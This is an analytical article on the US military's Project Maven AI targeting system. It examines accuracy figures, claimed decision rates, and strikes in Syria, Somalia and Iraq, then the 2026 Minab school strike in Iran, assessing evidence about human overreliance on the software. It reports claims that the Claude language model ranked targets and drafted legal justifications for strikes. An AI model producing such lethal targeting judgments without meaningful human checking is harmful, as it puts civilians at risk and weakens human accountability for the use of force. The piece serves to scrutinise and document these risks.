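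Maven's language model was Claude until the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. Palantir has since named xAI and OpenAI among its suppliers. Vision of Humanity, a site run by the Institute for Economics and Peace, describes Claude's role as putting intelligence reports into plain language. Mother Jones' *Killer AI is already here* (2026) quotes a Military Times account of a much larger role, in which Claude ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike. If that is right, the language model was involved at the stage where people are supposed to judge whether an attack is lawful. Although a draft isn't a legal decision, an officer who starts from a finished argument for striking has to think of the objections himself.

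Summaries are also harder to check than boxes. An analyst can check a box by looking inside it, but to check a summary of 40 reports he has to open the reports, because the summary doesn't show whether the model left one out. If the missing report said that a furniture company rented the warehouse last month, nothing on the screen would prompt him to look for it.

Some intelligence now reaches commanders without an analyst having written it. In September 2025 the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which ran part of Maven until 2026, said that by June 2026 Maven would begin sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence. The agency labels products that software makes without human involvement. This is an improvement on the practice in Israel, where reports sent to senior commanders had no similar label.

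### Twenty people and a thousand decisions

The Army's 18th Airborne Corps shaped the Smart System through the Scarlet Dragon exercises, which began in 2020. General John Cogbill, quoted by MeriTalk (2024), described the original idea as using AI to find possible targets over a broad area and then passing them digitally to whoever would shoot. In the first exercise, the software found a tank in satellite images, a person approved the target and a rocket launcher fired. The process took 743 minutes, which the corps later cut to less than one minute.

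Probasco's team interviewed members of the corps, Pentagon staff and contractors, and watched one exercise in June 2023. In the corps' exercises, a targeting cell of 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the 2,000-person cell that handled urgent targets in the Iraq war in 2003. The study therefore compares exercises with a war fought two decades earlier by a different organisation. CNA's *Iran war shows how AI speeds up military ‘kill chains’* wrongly describes this as the corps cutting a team of 2,000 to 20.

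An exercise against practice targets leaves out much of what makes targeting hard, such as families moving into a building unnoticed. General Michael Kurilla, who championed the project as the corps' commander, judged its progress by the efficiency of targeting. The comparison therefore shows how much work 20 people could do, but very little about how often they would have chosen the wrong target. The 2003 figure also depends on who counts as staff. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, has said that planning about 1,000 targets for the same war took 50 to 100 people six months.

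Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Maven at the start, told an interviewer that before this kind of software, analysts spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If that was true of the 2003 cell, its 2,000 people did about as much analysis as 60 people doing nothing else. Twenty people whom software had freed from all the gathering would have only a third as much time to think about the same number of targets. This comparison combines two rough figures from different settings, so it is weak evidence. But it shows how both sides could be partly right, since software may have removed mostly drudgery and still left less time for judgement.

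The same study is also the source of the figure of 1,000 decisions an hour. Probasco reports that Army leaders "hope" to reach this rate, and Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*, published the same month, calls it the "ultimate goal". The decisions include dismissing targets as well as choosing them, so reaching that rate wouldn't mean 1,000 strikes an hour.

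Vision of Humanity also calls the figure an objective, but then says that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, "seemingly confirmed" that the military had reached it. Cooper said that AI tools can cut processes from hours or days to seconds, which is a claim about how long a process takes, not how many targets the staff can get through in an hour. Software might sort a day's images in ten seconds, and the staff might still get through only 50 targets in the next hour.

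At 1,000 decisions an hour, a cell makes one every 3.6 seconds. If 20 people shared the work equally, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time to look at the image, check the law, choose the weapon and approve the strike. If only five of them approved strikes, each approval would get 18 seconds, and a lone commander who approved everything would have 3.6 seconds for each. If half the decisions were obvious dismissals that took ten seconds each, the 20 people sharing all the work could spend 134 seconds on each of the other 500.

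The rates that people have actually claimed are much lower:

| Claim | Per hour | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| One senior targeting officer's estimate for himself, without Maven | 30 | 2 minutes |
| The same officer's estimate with Maven | 80 | 45 seconds |
| Whole system with language models (5,000 targets a day) | 208 | 17 seconds |
| Army goal for a firing unit | 1,000 | 3.6 seconds |

Even on its first day, the 2026 campaign against Iran struck about 1,000 targets, an average of only 42 an hour, though strikes and decisions aren't the same thing. A thousand decisions an hour should therefore count as a goal. The goal isn't absurd, since 13 officers each handling 80 targets an hour would slightly exceed it. Each officer would have 45 seconds per target, and somebody else would have to do the rest of the work.

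### How often the vision software is right

According to commonly cited figures made public in 2024, Maven's software identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts in the 18th Airborne Corps. Under difficult conditions, the software's rate could fall to 30% or lower. Its training images included disproportionately many deserts, so it tended to do worse in other landscapes.

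Mother Jones gives the same figures, 60% in good conditions and 30% in bad weather, but describes them as the accuracy of Claude's target selection. This is very probably a mix-up, because the older figures come from software that finds objects in images and don't measure how well a language model ranks targets.

The 60% may be the share of tanks that the software found. If so, the other 40% never got a yellow box, which is bad for the soldiers those tanks might shoot at but doesn't by itself cause anyone's home to be bombed. For civilians, the important number is the share of boxes drawn around something harmless, which the 60% doesn't measure. A model that finds 60% of the tanks could be wrong about 2 of every 100 boxes it draws, or 50.

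In Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, puts the systems' baseline accuracy at 30% to 60%. She argues that using them isn't really different from indiscriminate targeting. That would follow if the figure were the share of boxes that are right and analysts accepted every box, but if analysts check each box and reject the wrong ones, inaccurate software mostly wastes their time. So her argument depends on her other claim, that people under pressure tend to accept what the software recommends.

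There is some evidence that Maven's operators didn't always defer to its algorithms. Soldiers told Probasco's team that they had noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed and had worked with its developers to improve it. Operators also switched off algorithms when their accuracy dropped, which overrules a machine more decisively than rejecting one box. But this happened while the corps was developing the system with engineers at hand, and it required people to notice the decline, which a unit that had stopped checking boxes would have no way of doing.

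Newer accuracy figures are hard to find. CSIS writes that the Smart System has by all accounts improved dramatically since the exercises, but it gives no accuracy rate. Image recognition has improved a lot since 2024, so the 60% figure is best treated as outdated. Better recognition does not necessarily protect civilians, however. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, found no evidence that early military AI reduced harm in Somalia.

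### How one error feeds the next

A single accuracy figure also doesn't measure how one model's output affects the way people read the next model's. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, which Airwars published with the AI Now Institute in July 2026, illustrates this with a fictional attack. Its publishers openly intend it as criticism, and the AI Now Institute says the project shows militaries "offloading life and death decisions to flawed technologies".

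In the story, software scanning satellite images flags trucks at a disused community centre. Someone enters the area with a phone and sends a text. The analyst doesn't speak the dialect and the duty translator is away, so he relies on a machine translation, which contains the words "launching soon". Those words trigger an emergency procedure, though a message about a new shop might contain them too.

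The phone belongs to a 30-year-old man called Christo. Another program has given him a risk score of seven out of ten, just enough to class him as a member of the enemy army. The evidence includes his social media posts, his contacts and his journeys near a base. The analyst has only three minutes to review the evidence because of the emergency. He skips some of it and confirms the score. His commanders quickly sign off and send a drone. Its software then identifies boxes being loaded into trucks and classifies four figures as men of military age by their size and walk. The analyst recommends an urgent strike.

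Errors can compound in a chain like this. If three models are each right nine times in ten and one mistake spoils the result, the whole chain is right only about 73% of the time. But using several models can also reduce false alarms if all of them must agree. Suppose that the translation, the score and the drone's vision software each wrongly flag one harmless person in ten, and that their errors are unrelated. Among 10,000 harmless people, an army that relied on any one of them would wrongly flag about 1,000, while an army that required all three to agree would flag about ten.

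Christo's case goes wrong because the checks aren't separate. The translation makes the situation look like an emergency, which leaves less time to examine the score, and once the score is confirmed, four people with boxes look like a rocket crew. If each later check repeated an earlier false alarm half the time, the number of harmless people who got through would rise from ten to 250. (These rates are invented.) Keeping the checks separate would help. For example, the person who watches the drone video could describe what he sees before anyone tells him about the text.

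The story is limited as evidence about Maven, partly because it is fictional. Airwars says that advanced militaries use the technology it depicts, but Christo's score resembles Lavender's scores much more than anything in CSIS's account of the Smart System. Maven's models do attach confidence scores to detections, according to Vision of Humanity, but scoring how much a shape resembles a launcher is different from scoring whether a man belongs to an army. The mistranslated text is the part most relevant to Maven, since language models now help process the reports that analysts read before they look at the images.

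### Do humans remain in only two of six stages?

Probasco's study describes soldiers practising six steps: identifying targets, locating them, filtering them down to the lawful ones, prioritising them, assigning them to firing units and firing. In that passage she doesn't divide the steps between people and machines, but according to later summaries of her work, Maven could perform four of them. The popular claim that AI now runs four of the six stages of the kill chain seems to take its stages from this list.

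Retellings disagree about which four steps these are. *Virtual Intelligence and the Kill Chain*, a Substack essay by chorrocks, leaves the legal filter and the decision to fire to people. A page on heltaher's personal site counts filtering among the steps that are "fully automated or substantially accelerated", although automating a step is very different from accelerating it. The page's diagram then switches to the six stages of US doctrine and colours find, fix, track and target as automated. In doctrine, an authorised person approves the strike during the target stage, so the diagram would give that stage to the machine.

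By July 2026 the claim had become more definite. *Человек в контуре — только на бумаге* ("The human in the loop, only on paper"), a Russian article by Antipov (2026), states in its headline that AI already controls four of the six stages, and it cites Airwars. But Airwars uses its own six stages, starting with sensors and data, and explains that it didn't copy any state's formal framework. In its story, people also act at several stages before the strike, but they act badly because they have no time.

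The count doesn't match Maven's workflow, in which people and software both take part in most of the six steps. Software proposes what the truck is, and a person accepts or rejects the label. Software ranks the weapons, and a person picks one. Operators can change the order of the targets, and a person orders the strike. According to public accounts, people also screen targets for legality, even if a language model drafts some of the reasoning. A separate human action is hardest to identify in the step of locating the target.

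American commanders instead distinguish AI that supports the kill chain from AI that controls it, according to Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*. This distinction is more useful than counting the stages that involve a person, but the same click can fall on either side of it. DiNapoli (2026) argues in *The End of the Loop* that the Pentagon should stop evaluating AI by whether a human is in or on the loop, and ask how far people keep control of the process. An analyst who accepts every box Maven draws is present at the identification step but controls nothing there. If the analyst rejects the box around the furniture truck, he has probably done more to prevent a wrongful death than anyone who clicks after him, yet both chorrocks and heltaher assign that step to the machine.

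## What is known of strikes that used Maven before 2026?

Outsiders can link Maven to only a few strikes before 2026. In the earliest, the software seems to have correctly identified what it detected.

### A vehicle near Barisha

One night in October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, friends were driving a 35-year-old farm labourer called Barakat home from an olive press. Most of the American surveillance was aimed at the compound. Shabibi reports that Maven detected a vehicle the human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. The attack blew off Barakat's right arm, partly disabled his left hand, and killed his friends Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo.

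Barakat says they were on their way home from work. The US military rejected his claim of harm. The Pentagon opened a second review after the broadcaster NPR investigated, but never released the results.

Maven's part in the attack became public only in 2026, in Katrina Manson's book about the programme. Il Foglio's *Così Drew Cukor ha messo l'intelligenza artificiale al centro della macchina bellica* (2026) also says that the military used Maven in the Baghdadi operation and in the one that killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, but the article is about Manson's book, so it doesn't independently confirm her account. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Manson says she sought out Drew Cukor, Maven's former chief, for her research. If the Barisha story came from Maven's builders, they had an obvious reason to remember a detection that people had missed, and the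 story may have grown more impressive with retelling.

In an accuracy test, this detection would count as a success because there was a vehicle. But the important facts were who was in it and where they were going, which the label "vehicle" doesn't indicate. A commander in the middle of a raid had to guess whether it was bringing fighters.

The decision to attack was therefore his, but the detection probably changed what happened, because the vehicle might well have driven on if nobody had noticed it. If it had been full of fighters, the same detection might have saved American lives. It isn't public whether the commander watched the vehicle himself, how long he had, or whether he knew that software had found it, so one can't tell whether he investigated the alert or just acted on it.

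### Somalia before and after Maven

Maven reached Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia, in December 2017. Its developers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than America's better-known wars.

Shabibi compared American strikes in the two years before Maven arrived with those in the two years after, using data from Airwars, which tracks alleged strikes as well as those the military declares. The Intercept published the same analysis under the title *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. The first three rows below come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), and the last is derived from them.

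| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mainly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, 35 more than before. The other 19 additional deaths are due to the higher toll per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from one in seven (about nine of 64) to one in five (about 31 of 153), but with counts this small, the difference could easily be chance.

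Looser rules for strikes are an obvious rival explanation. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities". According to The Intercept (2020), this removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike wouldn't injure or kill noncombatants. In *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump*, Oladipo (2026) adds that the changes that year lowered the threshold for drone strikes and moved approval from the White House to lower levels of command. Shabibi acknowledges the looser rules and also mentions a growing use of private contractors.

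The looser rules covered about nine of the 24 months before Maven and all 24 months after it, so a comparison of the two periods is partly a comparison of the rules. Yearly figures help to separate the effect of Maven from that of the rules. Amnesty International counted 14 American strikes in 2016, at least 35 in 2017 and at least 47 in 2018, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Civilian body count grows as US intensifies its war in Somalia* (2019). There were 63 in 2019, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Quietly Oversees Record-Breaking 58 Bombing Strikes In Somalia* (2026).

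The steepest rise therefore came in 2017, when Maven was in Somalia for at most the last few weeks. If 30 of that year's 35 strikes came in the nine months after the rules changed, the pace in those months would have been 40 a year, close to the 47 strikes in 2018.

Later strike counts in Somalia also suggest that policy mattered more than software. The Nation's *Trump’s Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault* counts 219 strikes in Trump's first term, 51 under Biden, and at least 190 in less than a year and a half of Trump's second term. Maven's models improved a lot during Biden's presidency, so if US Africa Command (AFRICOM) kept using them, better software coincided with far fewer strikes.

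Soon after Trump returned to office in January 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dropped a requirement for White House approval of strikes outside designated war zones. IBTimes UK reports that American forces carried out 124 strikes in Somalia that year, and that an AFRICOM spokeswoman confirmed the directive corresponded with the increase in strikes. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* describes an investigation of 884 air operations in four countries, which linked the civilian toll to the rules on who may authorise a strike and how much harm commanders may accept.

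Maven may still have made a difference. Looser rules make more strikes possible, and software that finds targets faster helps a command carry them out, much as Lavender's lists did in Gaza after commanders decided to bomb junior militants.

### How solid the Somalia counts are

The minimum deaths in the two periods add up to 104. But Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives a minimum of 91 for the whole campaign since 2007, counting only deaths that US forces have confirmed or that at least two credible sources reported. The analysis therefore seems to include reports with weaker sourcing. This would bias the comparison only if such reports were more common in one period than the other.

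It can also be hard to tell whose aircraft carried out a strike. A news report preserved by News Sniffer, which tracks changes to online articles, describes a United Nations analysis of 74 air strikes between January 2016 and October 2017. The analysis classed 14 as "US supported", and the UN blamed Kenyan forces for 42 of the 57 civilian casualties. *Appendix A* (2023), a dataset on the website of UCLA's Promise Institute, lists 329 likely American strikes from Airwars' records, of which AFRICOM had claimed 245.

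Because the numbers are small, the choice of dividing date also affects the comparison. *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports Amnesty's allegation that a strike near Illimey on 6 December 2017 killed five civilians, and quotes an official who calls Amnesty's conclusions incorrect. If the analysis counted those five deaths after Maven's arrival but they belong before it, the rise would be from 30 to 74 instead of from 25 to 79.

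Shabibi's finding is cautious. He says there is no evidence that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, and he calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in a large enough sample of strikes. The Intercept's headline is also accurate, but many readers will probably take it to mean that Maven caused the deaths.

The data are about equally consistent with Maven having raised or lowered the number of deaths per strike. The new rules may have left the rate unchanged at 0.39, with Maven raising it by a third to 0.52. Or the new rules alone might have doubled it to 0.78, with Maven cutting that by a third to 0.52. When Airwars and The Intercept asked Palantir about the findings, a spokesperson called Maven's technology critical to "the protection of civilians", but Bot Mutiny's account of the reply includes no figures to support that.

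### The strikes of 2 February 2024

On the night of 2 February 2024, American forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack on a base in Jordan killed three American soldiers. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command (CENTCOM), publicly credited Maven, telling Bloomberg, "We've been using computer vision to identify where there might be threats."

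According to TechSpot, Moore also said that every step involving AI ended with a person validating the result. CENTCOM had tried a separate program that recommended attack plans and weapons, but staff compared it with human planners and found it worse. Such public admissions are rare. Moore's remarks don't show how many of the 85 targets Maven helped to find, or what the people who validated them looked at.

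One strike hit a parked car in al-Qaim, an Iraqi town near the Syrian border. Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student, was standing a few metres away. Press.lv's *Проект Maven* reports that he had gone outside after hearing a noise in the sky, and that the explosion came seconds later. His brother Anmar identified his remains.

In a review released quietly in 2025, the Defense Department accepted that the night's strikes had killed one civilian. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation with The Independent, identified him as al-Rawi. His family had received a letter of condolence, dated 29 January 2025, with no explanation of how he died. They say the US military paid them no compensation.

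The reporters asked CENTCOM whether AI had caused the mistake. A spokesperson replied that a "comprehensive internal investigation" had taken place and that there was "no indication that AI was used" in the targeting process. But the spokesperson also said CENTCOM had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85 Moore had described.

Both answers could be true, but the first would then mean little, because investigators who never ask which software found a target will see no indication that any did. Airwars, which has read hundreds of American civilian-harm assessments, says they have not examined the technology used to select the target.

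Even if Maven found the car, al-Rawi's death wouldn't show that the software had made an error. The car may have been a lawful target that Maven identified correctly. If al-Rawi came outside only seconds before the explosion, a careful analyst might have missed him too. To judge Maven's role, we would need to know whether it flagged the car, how it labelled the car, and what anyone then did to check the label and the surrounding street.

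### The missing record

Each strike file could record those facts in a single entry. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's labels on machine-made intelligence would be a start, if they stayed with the information when it entered the strike file. Maven may already log these facts in records that the CENTCOM spokesperson couldn't see. But the people who investigate civilian deaths can't learn from those logs unless they can use them.

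Without such records, Maven's successes are also hard to identify. If an analyst calls off a strike because the software drew a box around a child, there are no deaths for Airwars to count. The military could cite these cases if it had recorded them.

The US struck a vehicle in Somalia on 1 April 2018, four months after Maven arrived there. AFRICOM first announced that it had killed five "terrorists", and admitted a year later that a woman and a child had died (The Intercept, 2019). The military's own investigation, described in an article carried by the Pulitzer Center (2023), shows that the Americans had not noticed the child, four-year-old Mariam Shilow Muse. After their first missile, they saw a single "survivor" running from the vehicle. They were actually seeing Mariam and a woman, Luul Dahir Mohamed, and a second missile killed them both. Software that reliably picked out people in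 drone video might have shown two figures instead of one. It isn't publicly known whether Maven was running on that video, so the strike isn't evidence that the software failed or that it should be used more.

Better records wouldn't settle the question quickly. Suppose that 20% of strikes without Maven harm civilians, and 14% of strikes with it do. To have a good chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 1,200 strikes, half of them with Maven. Shabibi's whole comparison had 217. The strikes would also need to be under similar rules and against similar targets, because staff might use Maven mostly for targets that are hard to find. Only the military could assemble such a sample. Marcus similarly writes in *Is AI already killing people by accident?* that nobody will really know whether AI helps or hurts until the military studies collateral damage empirically.

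Such a study would also need reliable counts of the dead. According to Airwars, American forces have acknowledged five civilian deaths in Somalia since 2007. Airwars' own count is at least 91. In spring 2025 AFRICOM stopped giving reporters casualty estimates, a pause it described as temporary.

*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, objects that no rule requires an independent audit after a strike causes grave civilian harm. An audit would be worthwhile, but auditors investigating al-Rawi's death would probably start with the same files CENTCOM had, and CENTCOM could not tell from them whether Maven had found the car.

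## Did AI choose the targets in the 2026 campaign against Iran?

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in a sworn declaration that AI had helped the military use more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 separate targets in four days. The Independent first reported the declaration, and Task & Purpose confirmed that it was authentic.

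Stanley's wording could cover anything from choosing the buildings to scheduling the aircraft. Admiral Brad Cooper, whose Central Command (CENTCOM) ran the American campaign, was a little more specific. According to The New Indian Express, he said that AI helped his staff process vast amounts of information quickly, while humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when. His statement leaves open what part AI played in proposing targets to them.

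Press reports gave the software a larger role. Military Times, citing The Washington Post, reports that Maven generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours. It adds that Anthropic's model Claude ranked targets by importance. Albergotti (2026), in the Semafor article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, agrees that Maven can suggest targets but describes Claude's job as scanning and summarising documents. He spoke to former officers and people familiar with the campaign, while Military Times gives no source for the ranking claim, so it is uncertain whether Claude ranked targets.

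Software can also generate coordinates for a target that a person chose. For example, an analyst might have decided in 2015 that a barracks was worth bombing, and software might have worked out last winter where the missile should land. Since "hundreds" is presumably fewer than 1,000, a good part of the first day's targets may have had coordinates from another source.

### Why the pace of strikes doesn't give the review time

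People can do most of the thinking about a fixed target long before the war, so a rate of a thousand targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, doesn't show how long they considered each one. Albergotti's sources say that the United States has compiled its target list for the region over decades, and that military lawyers scrutinise it.

The American strike on an Iranian nuclear site in 2025 is an extreme case. Two people had studied the site for 15 years and helped to develop a bomb that could reach it, according to the U.S. Army's *'Historically successful' strike on Iranian nuclear site*.

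The official totals are also consistent with staff having prepared most of the target list in advance. If American forces hit about 1,000 targets on the first day and 2,000 in four days, they averaged about 330 a day over the next three days. Both totals are rounded, and the pace could have fallen for other reasons, such as a shortage of aircraft or missiles.

But an old target file may have been studied for years or left unopened, so the amount of checking just before the attack matters a lot. Officials told Bloomberg that negotiations with Iran collapsed shortly before the operation, which left only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets. Albergotti's experts say that human reviewers would normally recheck the targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before an attack.

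Spending an hour on each of 1,000 targets would take 42 people three eight-hour shifts each. A headquarters planning a war could probably find 42 people, though perhaps not 42 who are good at reading satellite images. It could also have delayed the attack. Laurie Blank, a special counsel in the Pentagon's legal office under President Biden, makes this point in NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* by distinguishing haste during combat from a rush to hit pre-planned targets in an operation "launched by choice".

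### How a school stayed on the target list

The targets on the first day included an elementary school in Minab, a city near the Strait of Hormuz. The fullest account of how this happened is *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, a September 2026 Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times. Its main sources are officials directly involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry, who spoke anonymously and said they could share only part of what they knew.

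American intelligence had classified the site years earlier as belonging to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful force in Iran's military. This was correct when the building was part of the neighbouring naval base, but it was fenced off and converted into a school more than a decade before the war, according to an Associated Press assessment in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Amnesty International dates the dividing wall to between 2013 and 2016. By 2018, satellite images showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The school also had a website and appeared in Iranian business listings.

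By 2019 at least one American analyst had noticed the changes and made notes about them, but in a system that was not connected to the main database used for targeting. Someone drawing up a list of targets would have had no reason to come across the notes. The main database still listed the site as a Guard facility on the day of the strike.

The New York Times reported in June that targeting officials had used seven-year-old satellite images that didn't show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the dates, because the wall and the playground were already there in early 2019, seven years before the strike. The images may have been older than reported or too coarse to show the markings, or they may have shown the changes without anybody recognising a school. If the images predated the conversion, even a careful reviewer couldn't have found the school in them and would have needed to ask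 for newer ones.

In the last days of February, the administration demanded an overwhelming assault that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond. The Revolutionary Guard's navy was a high priority for CENTCOM. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven along with other potential targets, and it came out as one of the recommended targets for the first day.

In past conflicts, staff took hours to prepare such lists. Before the attack on Iran, Maven did much of that work in several minutes. Even the slower process may not have included much of a check on a site like the school. Part of the work was assessing how the targets fitted the operation's objectives. If ten people spent eight hours on a list of 1,000, they had less than five minutes for each target. That is long enough to see that a Guard naval site fits a plan to cripple the Guard's navy, but probably too short to find out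 whether it is still a naval site. Still, someone who handles the entries one by one might stop at something odd, and that is much less likely when software sorts the whole list in minutes.

### The reviewers who never saw the site

Pentagon teams working to prevent civilian harm might also have looked at what surrounded the target. The Biden administration built up these teams after an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021. They mapped the civilian surroundings of a target, assessed who might be there and proposed less dangerous ways to strike.

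Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismantled most of these teams. People with direct knowledge told Bloomberg that he cut them by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 staff, and that CENTCOM's own team went from ten people to one. Nobody from the teams reviewed the Minab site, though such reviews had become routine without being mandatory. The officials blamed the lack of a review partly on the cuts and partly on a decision to keep the teams out of planning.

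Team size matters a lot when time is short. Reviewing 1,000 targets for ten minutes each takes about 167 hours, which is a little over two working days for ten people but 21 for one. A lone reviewer could still have picked out the sites closest to homes and schools. The officials weren't sure that a review would have raised questions about Minab. A review seems to have had a decent chance of doing so, since the reviewers' job was to find out which civilians were nearby and a web search could have turned up the school.

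In September, Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman, included the cuts in a resolution to impeach Hegseth. Massie also accuses Hegseth of removing the military's most senior lawyers and trying to repeal civilian-protection requirements imposed by Congress, in a text that DeCamp (2026) quotes at length in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*. These are a political opponent's charges, though Bloomberg's sources independently describe the staff cuts.

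### Approval and two missiles

The target still had to pass the usual reviewers, who traditionally include intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. The New Indian Express, summarising Bloomberg, reports that confidence in the military classification stayed high through all these reviews. The public accounts don't identify the person who approved the strike or describe what that person saw.

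Adding reviewers does little good if they all start from the same wrong record. A lawyer who asks whether the United States may bomb a Guard naval facility during a war with Iran will probably conclude that it may. That conclusion would be correct for the site described in the database, but it would not protect the children in the actual building.

Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and its grounds. According to a photo caption in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*, the two reported strikes were about 40 minutes apart. If that is right, there was some time to notice what the first missile had hit, but nobody has said publicly whether anyone was watching or could have stopped the second.

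The missiles seem to have hit their intended targets. Satellite images showed that the attack also hit half a dozen other buildings in the compound, and Jeffrey Lewis, a specialist in such images, saw "very precise targeting" (Michigan Public (2026)). People familiar with the strike told The Washington Post that the school building had been on a target list, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). A more accurate weapon would therefore not have helped, because the people who sent the missiles were wrong about what the building was.

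### How many people died

In March, Iranian state media reported at least 175 deaths, and Military Times reported at least 168, citing UN and Iranian officials. But in early April, Minab's general prosecutor put the final toll at 156. According to DeCamp, that total consists of 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a school bus driver, a technician from a nearby clinic and the unborn child of a pregnant teacher.

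A United Nations fact-finding mission also counted at least 156 dead, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes* (2026). Bloomberg reported more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. The prosecutor's figure of 120 covers only pupils, which may explain the small difference in the number of children.

Banafsheh Zand, an Iranian-American journalist, doubted the early figures. She told Fox News in March that only regime sources had confirmed them, and asked what 65 boys would be doing in a girls' school. The prosecutor later listed 73 boys and 47 girls, so if his list is right, "girls' school" was a poor description. An official who wanted to exaggerate is unlikely to have lowered the toll from 175 to 156, which is a modest reason to trust the later count, though the UN mission may have drawn on the same Iranian records.

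### What the UN mission found

The UN mission reported in September that it had reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. According to *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), the mission concluded that American forces had intentionally targeted the school building, and rejected the possibility that a missile meant for the base had gone astray.

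The Americans could have hit the building deliberately without knowing it was a school, and the mission's other findings fit that reading much better than one in which they knew. It found that the United States had not taken every feasible step, as the law requires, to check whether the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". The mission would have had little reason to fault the verification if it thought the attackers already knew the building was a school.

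The duty to verify targets comes from the rules on precaution in attack and is the same whether or not a military uses Maven. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* explains that no fixed set of checks applies to every strike, because what is feasible depends on the case. At Minab, the attacker had years to update the file, chose when to start the war and could have found the school online, so it is hard to argue that a better check wasn't feasible.

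The 18-page report isn't binding. It also covers a second American strike that day, which scattered tungsten pellets over a sports complex and homes in Lamerd and killed 22 people, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The mission also criticized Iran's government, accusing it of crimes against humanity (Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*).

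### Three explanations

Albergotti's article appeared on 18 March, when many critics already suspected AI. His sources blamed the thousands of people who gather intelligence and analyse satellite photos for target lists. They said analysts failed to recognise changes in the images, and either missed the public information about the school or failed to put it in the database. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake and might have prevented it, because software can take in far more information than people.

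Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, an analysis from March, says that the investigation was considering human failure, an AI-assisted targeting system or some combination of the two, and that officials close to the inquiry also thought the AI explanation unlikely.

By September, officials involved in the inquiry gave Bloomberg a longer list of causes: outdated intelligence, a compressed schedule, the staff cuts and overreliance on AI. They said some CENTCOM personnel had expected Maven to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind potential targets. It isn't clear why they expected this.

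A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, has since called Bloomberg's account inaccurate, according to *Geneva's Empty KILLER ROBOT Mandate, Ongoing Wars, Palantir in the Spotlight*, Paro and Yirak's notes to a podcast critical of the company.

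| Who | What went wrong | What part AI played |
|---|---|---|
| Albergotti's sources, March | People missed the school or failed to record it | None in causing the mistake |
| Officials in the inquiry, to Bloomberg, September | Old intelligence, haste, staff cuts and overreliance on Maven | Some staff expected Maven to flag bad intelligence |
| Palantir | The company isn't responsible for the data | No evidence that its software was at fault |

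These explanations conflict less than they seem to. People created the outdated record and failed to correct it, as Albergotti's sources said. Others may then have checked less carefully because they thought Maven would warn them. Palantir could also be right that its contract made the government responsible for data quality. Two people familiar with the contracts told Bloomberg the same, but added that users of tools like Maven often come to understand those tools differently from what the contracts say.

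The September account is probably the best available on overreliance, because its sources took part in the inquiry, while Albergotti's knew only some aspects of the campaign. But its sources are anonymous, and the report they describe is unpublished. The account also doesn't give the number of people who misunderstood Maven or show that any of them handled the Minab file.

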